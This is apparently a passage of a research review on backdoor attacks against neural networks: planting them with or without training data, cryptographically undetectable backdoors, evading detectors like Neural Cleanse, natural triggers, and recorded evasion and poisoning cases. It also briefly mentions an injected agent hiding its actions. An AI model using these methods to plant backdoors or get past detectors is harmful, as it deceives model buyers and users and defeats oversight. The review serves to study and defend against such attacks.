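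### Rebuilding training data from the model

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, assumed an attacker who has the whole model but none of its training or test data. The obvious approach is to add a trigger to other images and continue training the model on them. When they tried this on a face-recognition network with a public set of other people's faces, the trigger worked on 99% of those faces but only 36% of faces from the original dataset. This training changes the weights only slightly, which wasn't enough to override what the network had already learned about the people in that dataset.

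So they used the model to produce substitute training data. For each person the network could recognise, they started with an average of many faces from an unrelated dataset and adjusted the pixels until the network classified the image as that person with high confidence. A targeted adversarial attack uses much the same calculation but limits the size of the change. Most of the resulting pictures looked nothing like the person, but training on them preserved the network's ability to recognise real photographs.

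Liu and colleagues also computed the trigger from the model. They chose only its shape and position, then adjusted the pixels inside it until one well-connected neuron responded strongly. An arbitrary logo affects many neurons a little, and making the network respond to it would take large changes that damage its normal performance. They then retrained the later layers on two copies of each reconstructed picture, one with its proper label and one with the trigger and the attacker's label.

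The trigger worked on 90.8% to 100% of inputs from the original datasets across four classifiers, which recognised faces, spoken words, ages and the sentiment of sentences. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points. In a driving simulator, billboards carrying the trigger made the car leave the road. Liu and colleagues' timings for the face network add up to about 87 hours on a laptop, although they write that their method can alter a very complex model within a day. The other models took about two to seven hours.

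### Editing the weights directly

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) shows how to plant a backdoor without retraining the model. A trained network has many neurons that contribute little to its normal answers. The attacker picks some that respond differently when the trigger is present, changes their weights to exaggerate the difference, and connects them strongly to the class they want the model to output.

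The attacker needs some ordinary inputs to test which neurons the network can do without. Hong and colleagues used 50 to 250, which could come from public sources as long as they resembled the training data. On CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for the trigger to work every time, while conventional poisoning needed at least 1,000 training samples for a comparable result. Many adversarial attackers also need auxiliary data.

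Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, removed even that requirement. They alter one neuron in each layer to form a chain. The first neuron works as a switch and depends only on the pixels where the trigger will go. Its output for an image x is

$$s(x) = \max\left(0,\; \lambda - \sum_{n} \left|w_n (x_n - \delta_n)\right|\right)$$

where xₙ is the brightness of pixel n, δₙ is the trigger's brightness there, wₙ is a weight and λ is a small positive number. If the image contains the exact trigger, every difference is zero and the output is λ. The rest of the chain amplifies this signal until it decides the final answer. If the mismatch adds up to λ or more, the output is zero and the chain does nothing. The attacker needs no data because they can calculate a suitable trigger from the weights and can expect ordinary images almost never to match it.

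If λ is 0.1 and every weight has a size of 0.5, the switch stays off when one pixel differs from the trigger by a fifth of the brightness range. This keeps the backdoor from activating by accident, but a yellow sticker photographed in changing daylight would rarely match the trigger that closely. Cao and colleagues inserted their triggers digitally, so their success rate applies to uploaded files rather than to signs on a street.

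The table compares the three methods. The figures for Liu and colleagues leave out the driving simulator, except for the times.

| | Liu and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker holds | the model | the model and 50 to 250 similar samples | the model |
| How the weights change | retraining on reconstructed inputs | direct edits | direct edits to one neuron per layer |
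| Success of the trigger | 90.8% to 100% | 96% to 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy lost on clean inputs | 0.2 to 3.5 points | up to about 3 points | 0.02 to 2.7 points |
| Time | about 2 to 87 hours | minutes to an hour | under a second |

Cao and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and dataset, all for image classification, and accuracy fell most on the two ImageNet networks. They left language tasks and transformers, the design behind today's large language models, to future work. They also note that an earlier "data-free" attack by Lv and others still required a substitute dataset, so the label can be as misleading here as it is for adversarial attacks.

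### Getting the victim to use the altered model

These attackers need a victim to run their version of the model, but they don't need training data. This can happen when a company pays someone else to train its classifier, or when someone downloads a model from a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can share an altered copy of a model under a new name.

A third route is the training code. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who tampers with the code that calculates the loss. The victim then runs that code on their own data, which the attacker never sees.

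An unknown person who uploads a model still has to give people a reason to choose it. Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in two public image networks and also trained them on the public benchmark that people would use to compare them. The backdoored versions scored 2.7 and 0.3 points higher than the originals, so a developer who chose by score alone would have preferred them. Their triggers worked on 99% and 66.4% of the benchmark's images. The researchers did not upload the models, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how many people would have chosen them.

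Shared model files can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file, which is a different attack. Security software can look for suspicious instructions in a file, but a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers that the model uses in its normal computations. Counts of "malicious models" on a sharing site may therefore include few or no backdoors, and the experiments described here don't estimate how many backdoored models people download.

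Anyone who downloads a public model to tamper with it already has everything they need for a white-box adversarial attack on people who use the original. A backdoor also requires altering the model and getting somebody to adopt it, but one trigger then works on nearly every input, with no new calculation for each one. The adversarial attack is less trouble for an outsider who wants a single wrong answer from a known public model. A contractor who already supplies the model doesn't need to get anyone to adopt it, and may find the backdoor easier.

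The attacker normally also has to deliver the trigger later, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that activating a backdoor doesn't have to involve changing the input. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an attack that uses neither a trigger nor the training data. The attacker fine-tunes the model to assign a whole kind of input to a chosen class, and preserves its other answers by training it to imitate the original model. A sign classifier altered this way might misread every stop sign of one design without the attacker having to go near any of them.

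### Backdoors that a buyer cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a careful buyer could discover a backdoor by testing. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant digits. It could then sell this service to applicants.

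The first method works on any classifier and doesn't require its training data. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature checker into the model and treats some digits of each application as a possible signature for the rest. In ordinary applications the signature is invalid, so the classifier behaves normally. When the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer.

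The bank could test the model on as many applications as it had time for and still not find one that activates the backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Someone who inspected the model's internals might notice the checker, but still couldn't produce a valid signature, even after seeing other people's altered applications.

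The second method hides the backdoor even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models, and here the company does train on the bank's data. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, which decides by the sign of a sum:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\left(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\right)\right)$$

The training algorithm is supposed to choose the numbers in each gᵢ at random and then learn only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company instead chooses each gᵢ so that adding a secret vector k to an application shifts every product gᵢ · x by about one half plus some whole number. This shift reverses the sign of every cosine in the sum, which reverses the decision.

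Without k, the numbers look random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling them apart from numbers generated without a backdoor would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. A second version of the backdoor, for a network with a different kind of neuron, relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a large random graph.

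With this method, unlike the signature method, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the original from the altered version, recover k and use it on other applications. The proof also covers only networks whose first layer stays random. Developers normally train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive that.

They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to assume it may contain a backdoor. High accuracy on test data doesn't rule one out. Tests of resistance to adversarial examples don't either, because a backdoored model can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input can be changed slightly to reverse the model's answer.

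Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers, has one more layer, and doesn't change under gradient descent. A buyer might suspect a problem, though, if further training had no effect.

A buyer can guard against a backdoor without finding it. One way is to demand proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure, which must also cover where the random numbers came from. Another is to run the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This averaging cancels the effect of small changes to the input, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's change will be. A supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger change, and raising the noise to match eventually makes the classifier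 less accurate.

Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why an attacker might prefer such a backdoor to a model's existing weaknesses. Anyone may be able to find and exploit an ordinary adversarial example, but the backdoor works only for people with the key. It can also work with a much smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, the geometric theorems guarantee an error within a distance on the order of √d, while the backdoor needs about d^ε, where ε is a small positive number the attacker chooses. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, the distances are 100 and about 2.5, ignoring constant factors.

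### How detectors work and how attackers avoid them

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) introduced a detection method that in effect runs an adversarial attack on the suspect model. For each class, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign nearly every input to that class. If a tiny patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor. The paper reports that the method worked well on backdoors planted with and without training data.

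Hong and colleagues evaded the detector by using larger triggers. On handwritten digits, with triggers larger than 12 by 12 pixels, the detector flagged their models at most 10% of the time, and the triggers still worked more than 98% of the time. With an 8 by 8 pixel trigger, they escaped detection completely by accepting a success rate of 93%.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if none of the defender's test inputs activates the switch, the altered network has exactly the same outputs and gradients on those inputs as a clean network with those few neurons removed. A detector that uses only outputs or gradients on those inputs therefore can't tell the two networks apart. Fine-tuning on those inputs doesn't remove the backdoor either, because the inactive neurons have gradients of zero and their weights never change. In experiments, the backdoor also got past all six defences the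 researchers tried.

The proof doesn't cover a defender who examines the weights directly. A defender who knew about this attack could look for a chain of neurons in which each depends on only one neuron in the previous layer, since such chains are unusual. An attacker could presumably disguise the chain.

Hong and colleagues doubt that a complete defence is possible, because somebody who edits a network can change millions or billions of parameters by any amount, while an adversarial attacker might be allowed to change 1,024 pixels by at most 3% each. They compare the buyer's task to finding every hidden function in a compiled program. Like Goldwasser and colleagues, they suggest asking suppliers to prove how they trained the model, but in 2021 they considered such proofs possible in principle and too inefficient to use.

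These tests of attacks against detectors used image classifiers and date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how well newer detectors would work, particularly on large language models.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A search for hidden triggers also finds them in models that nobody has altered. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 ordinary models (40 for images, 14 for text and two for computer programs). They looked for fixed changes that would make a model give a chosen wrong answer on most inputs without changing what a person would see or understand. They found 315 of these "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. The best of three existing scanners found 65.

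In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class. A backdoor that other researchers planted in a model for the same task used a patch five times as large. In a model that classified film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the reviews tested.

Some other natural backdoors are less convincing. One type replaces half the picture with half of a picture from another class. It worked 99.95% of the time on 20 image models, but a classifier that changes its answer when half the image shows something else hasn't obviously made a mistake.

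The attacker needs the model and a small number of inputs to find these triggers, usually 100 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for ImageNet. The attacker doesn't change the weights or the training data, so by the usual definition this is an adversarial attack. The triggers resemble the universal perturbations from the no-box experiments, except that a trigger can be visible and the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives.

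Tao and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the training data. They computed triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on networks with different designs. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time. An outsider who can't get a model's weights might therefore find a usable trigger on a surrogate model trained on the same public dataset.

Defences against planted backdoors worked poorly against natural ones. One method lays other pictures over a suspicious input, because a planted trigger usually still controls the answer when other features are mixed in. Against one common type of natural trigger, it protected only three of 20 models well. Retraining a model on its own natural triggers worked better. In one network it cut the success of patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by about two points, but it did nothing against the half-and-half pictures.

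Natural triggers have also led detectors to flag many clean models as backdoored, according to earlier research cited by Tao and colleagues. If a scanner finds a small patch that makes a classifier label every road sign "speed limit", the buyer knows the classifier is unsafe to use near anyone who has the patch, but can't tell from the patch alone whether somebody planted the vulnerability.

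## Recorded attacks and what practitioners report

Criminals have been changing inputs to get past trained models for about two decades, without needing training data. Their methods are much cruder than the ones researchers test. Records of attacks are incomplete and probably miss more poisoning than evasion. A survey of people who build AI systems provides a separate check on the claim, because respondents reported which parts of those systems outsiders can reach.

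### Spam and phishing

Spam filters were among the first targets. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers misspelled words that filters associate with spam and added words common in ordinary email, which they guessed from a vocabulary. In 2005, spammers began putting the message inside an image, where text-based filters couldn't detect it. These tricks all work on a filter that has already been trained, and a spammer can test them by sending mail to their own account.

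Phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords or money, have to get past similar software. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) checked whether real attackers use the methods in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then got data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

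According to NIST, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain pages. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and the researchers found no sign that any had used an optimisation method like projected gradient descent.

The 100 pages are about 2% of 4,600, but this isn't the share of phishers who try to fool the detector. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues report about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022 alone. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training set, and the researchers looked closely at only a small subset of the rest. A phisher who builds an unusual page may also confuse a detector by accident.

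The way these detectors sort pages can also hide successful attacks from analysts. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that compares each page with the websites of known brands and calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates one of them. It flags pages with high scores as phishing, lets pages with low scores through, and queues the rest for an analyst. A page that fooled the detector completely would get a low score and never reach the queue. The queue therefore contains attacks that only partly worked, and a skilled attacker who used gradients might never appear in it. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

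A phishing page that gets past the software still has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded the detector's stricter threshold, without saying that the study was about phishing. Some of the pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts. But most of the pages the company supplied were so badly made that the researchers expected most people to be suspicious. Blurring a logo may get a page past the detector but also alert the victim, so phishers have a reason to keep changes small even without a set perturbation budget.

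Phishers can also avoid the model altogether. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studies messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. All of them had passed every layer of security. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool to overcome cloaking, in which a website shows harmless content to automated scanners and the real page to people. If a scanner never receives the phishing page, the attacker gets past the security system without making a model misclassify anything.

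Large companies rarely rely on a single model, so an attack that works on the model alone may fail against the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers. The first layers block mass activity, including attacks that depend on sending many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The result is also delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which message caused it.

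A public contest in 2021 gives some idea of how much skill matters. Participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winning team last, so the winners may have saved queries by spending more time. Researchers rarely measure this effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

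### Masks, wigs and other people's faces

Fraudsters have also attacked face recognition. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verifies people's identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people trying to claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Some wore masks, and others used deepfakes or showed the camera pictures or videos of somebody else. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs and fake driver's licences to get through ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The 80,000 figure includes only attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded.

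NIST counts all of these as evasion, but they fit the definition of an adversarial example to different degrees. If someone wears a mask to look like another person and the model accepts it, they have deliberately altered an input and caused a trained model to make a mistake. If they hold up a photograph of the other person, the face-matching model correctly identifies the face, and the mistake is in the check for a live person, which may not use a trained model. Whether the wigs fit the definition depends on details of the case. If the fake licence showed the man in the same wig, the software correctly matched the two faces, and the error was accepting the licence.

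*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) urges researchers to base their definition of an adversarial example on at least one real system and on what its attackers realistically do. Fraudsters don't have to start with a particular photograph and alter it slightly, so by that standard a mask is as much an adversarial example as an image with carefully adjusted pixels. Researchers have also printed patterned glasses frames that make face recognition fail or mistake the wearer for somebody else. These frames differ from a wig anyone can buy mainly in that the researchers had to work out the pattern.

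The fraudsters in the ID.me cases needed no training data, which supports the claim if "adversarial attack" includes any attack through a model's inputs. But if the term covers only inputs computed to fool a model, these cases are evidence that criminals find other methods easier.

In a more technical attack in China in 2018, two people took high-definition photographs of strangers and animated them with a deepfake app. They then used a phone modified to bypass its camera and feed the images directly to the government's face-recognition system. This let them set up a shell company under false identities and issue fake tax invoices. Eykholt and colleagues call it "more of a brute-force attack" because the system apparently let the pair try as often as they liked without penalty.

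### Demonstrations and crimes

The tax fraud is a case study in ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS includes crimes and many demonstrations by researchers. The table shows five of its cases, based on descriptions by NIST and by Eykholt and colleagues.

| Target | Who was responsible | Method | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's email filter | security researchers | trained a surrogate on scores that the filter left in email headers | no |
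| Kaspersky's malware detector | the company's own researchers | trained a surrogate on the detector's answers | no |
| Cylance's malware detector | researchers | found a universal attack, which works on many files | no |
| Clearview AI's face recognition | security researchers | found source code and passwords on a badly configured server | no |
| China's tax system | two fraudsters | fed deepfakes to the system through a modified phone | yes |

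The Proofpoint and Kaspersky attacks closely follow the laboratory method of training a surrogate on the target's outputs. Both attacks needed a steady supply of outputs but not the company's training data. Proofpoint exposed its outputs by accident, since anyone who sent an email through the service could read the email's score. In the Clearview case, the researchers found the leak but didn't attack the model. An attacker could have used the leaked information to prepare adversarial examples, although a company that exposes its source code this way might expose its training data too.

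NIST says that the malware and email demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) sorts ATLAS cases and well-known papers by how realistic they are. In some cases, it argues, the attack works but it isn't clear who would want to carry it out. In others, the attack wouldn't achieve the attacker's supposed goal, so nobody would have a reason to try it.

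Statistics can obscure the difference between research demonstrations and attacks by real adversaries. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, analyse 89 "real-world" attack scenarios from ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and the research literature. A total that includes demonstrations partly reflects what researchers choose to study.

### Poisoning and attacks that nobody notices

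The best-known case that people describe as poisoning is probably Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day. Microsoft had designed it to learn from its conversations, and users got it to post racist messages. Some of those messages were users' own words, which they had told Tay to repeat, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned. Practitioners have reported poisoning and evasion in an earlier industry survey that Grosse and colleagues cite. But Carlini and colleagues looked for poisoning through expired domains and found none.

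This short list is hard to interpret because poisoning is more difficult to notice than evasion. After an evasion attack, the altered input may still be available, and an analyst can see that someone blurred the logo. After a poisoning attack, the developers see only a model that makes mistakes, as every model does, perhaps months after they collected the data. They would have to suspect an attack and then find a few hundred bad examples among thousands or millions. The small number of recorded cases could mean that poisoning is rare, or that it is common and developers mistake it for ordinary data errors.

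Evasion can go unnoticed too, especially when it succeeds. If a prompt injection also makes the agent hide what it did, the user won't know to report it.

How easily an operator can spot an attack in progress depends on the method. Eykholt and colleagues ran the Square Attack 100 times against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Their detector compared each query with the last 50 to look for near-copies, and it caught 76 attacks after an average of about 17 queries. Attackers could nearly always evade it by sending more than 35 unrelated images between rounds, which made the attack slower and more expensive. Because this kind of detector relies on repeated queries, it would not catch somebody wearing a wig, who may need only one attempt.

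Many operators may not be looking for attacks. Eykholt and colleagues found that three of the four ATLAS cases they studied involved a system open to repeated queries, with no apparent discussion of monitoring or logging.

Incident counts also depend on what attackers want. Cheating an identity check or getting a phishing page past a filter pays immediately. Fewer people can profit from making a road-sign classifier less accurate, however easy it is. Companies may also keep attacks secret to protect their reputations. The large number of recorded evasion attempts shows that ordinary criminals can attack models through their inputs, but it doesn't show that poisoning would have been harder for them.

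### What outsiders can reach

Grosse and colleagues worked around missing incidents by asking practitioners what an attacker could access. Between April and July 2023, they recruited people through Twitter, LinkedIn, Slack groups for AI practitioners and their own contacts. Participants had to work with AI directly, so people who only used ChatGPT didn't qualify. The survey was anonymous and unpaid, and 201 of the 271 participants answered all the questions. Just over half had models in production.

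Each participant chose one project and said whether its training data, model, inputs and outputs were open to third parties, under access control or not accessible. The table shows the main results. Participants not counted in the table gave another answer or none.

| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model weights | 7.7% | 75.5% |
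| Inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

Among these systems, those that outsiders could send inputs to outnumbered those whose training data they could access by six to one. This is some of the most direct evidence for the claim because it comes from the people who run the systems rather than from researchers' assumptions.

Adversarial attacks are easier to mount than attacks through the training data only when they don't require the model's weights. Grosse and colleagues calculate that 34.6% of the systems gave outsiders the access needed for a black-box adversarial attack. Only 4.1% gave them the access needed for a white-box one, slightly less than the 4.7% that were open to a backdoor through the training data. Another 7.4% of the participants accepted inputs from outsiders but showed them no results, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer.

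The figure for training data is also too low because it covers only the finished dataset. Among participants who said their training data was inaccessible, at least 42% got 1% or more of it from public sources, and 10% got more than three-quarters of it there. In the whole survey, 30.3% used no public training data and 20.7% didn't answer the question, so about half used some or didn't know. An attacker who could tamper with all of those public sources could reach the training data of at least as many systems as they could query. But no attacker could tamper with all of them, since some may be government databases that outsiders can't edit. The true figure is therefore between 6.6% and about half, and the survey doesn't have enough detail to narrow that range.

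Almost half of the participants (48.1%) also fine-tuned models that somebody else had trained, which could expose them to backdoors planted in the weights.

The survey may also underestimate how many systems an adversarial attacker can query. Grosse and colleagues count a company's clients as insiders and use "third party" to mean anybody. An attacker can become a client by paying for an account, and so may be able to query some systems listed as closed to third parties.

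### How much data and how many queries

Grosse and colleagues conclude that academic studies overestimate what attackers of both kinds can do. They compared their survey results with an earlier review of research on poisoning. The attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data in 13 of 16 poisoning papers, and more in the other three. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 used the 10% to 30% range. But fewer than 10.7% of the survey's participants took a share in that range from public sources. Most took none of their data from public sources, a little or a lot.

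This is a strong objection to those studies but a weaker one to poisoning in general. The more recent experiments on web-scale data succeeded by poisoning 250 documents or 0.00025% of a dataset. Those results don't apply directly to most of the companies in the survey, which had much smaller datasets. Several of the most common answers described training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and 250 poisoned examples would be a quarter of a set of 1,000.

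The problem for black-box adversarial attacks is the number of queries they need. Grosse and colleagues asked how many queries a third party could make in total while the model was available. They compared the answers with the minimum number needed by each of 11 published attacks.

| Queries | Participants who set this limit | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
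| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, which was one of the least common limits among the systems. This mismatch between research and practice, which Grosse and colleagues point out, matters less than it seems to because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system with a higher limit or none, and these make up 24.1% of the sample. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could work on 28.8% to 44.4% of the systems. Cutting the number of queries from 1,000 to 100 therefore raises the share of vulnerable systems by only about five percentage points, and most of the further gain would come from attacks that need far fewer than 100.

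The sample also has limits. Participants volunteered, and people who answer a long unpaid survey about their AI projects may be more interested than their colleagues in how those projects are run. About three-quarters of their employers had headquarters in North America or Europe, and the survey was only in English. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about six percentage points, but they calculated it as if the sample were random. Each project also counts equally, whether an unfinished prototype or a service with millions of users.

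The answers also date from 2023, before companies widely used AI agents that read email and web pages. A stranger may be able to send inputs to such an agent even when its company considers it closed to third parties, so a similar survey today might find more systems open to adversarial attacks. It might also find more training data from the public web.

### What practitioners worry about

Companies don't necessarily worry most about the attacks that outsiders can mount most easily. Poisoning ranked high among companies' worries in a 2020 industry survey by Microsoft, which Eykholt and colleagues cite as evidence of concern about attacks on AI. This is consistent with the access figures, because people also consider how much damage an attack would do, and poisoning can do more lasting damage.

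Other surveys found that many practitioners were unaware of attacks on AI or unconcerned about them. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that security teams haven't prioritised defences from research because the attackers they face use simple tactics. At a research seminar in 2022, some participants from industry summed this up as "Real attackers guess." Grosse and colleagues suggest that low concern may also be reasonable for companies that give outsiders little access.

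Lack of knowledge is another possible reason. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) studied why companies use so few of these defences in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, and the title suggests that some people who build models don't see security as their job. But in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, participants with more experience in security or AI security were not measurably stricter about access to their data or models. Participants with more AI experience did use less public data, as did companies with more mature AI projects, so poisoning may be more likely to succeed against beginners.

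Grosse and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack on their systems. The answers averaged about 50 but varied too widely for the researchers to draw any conclusions.
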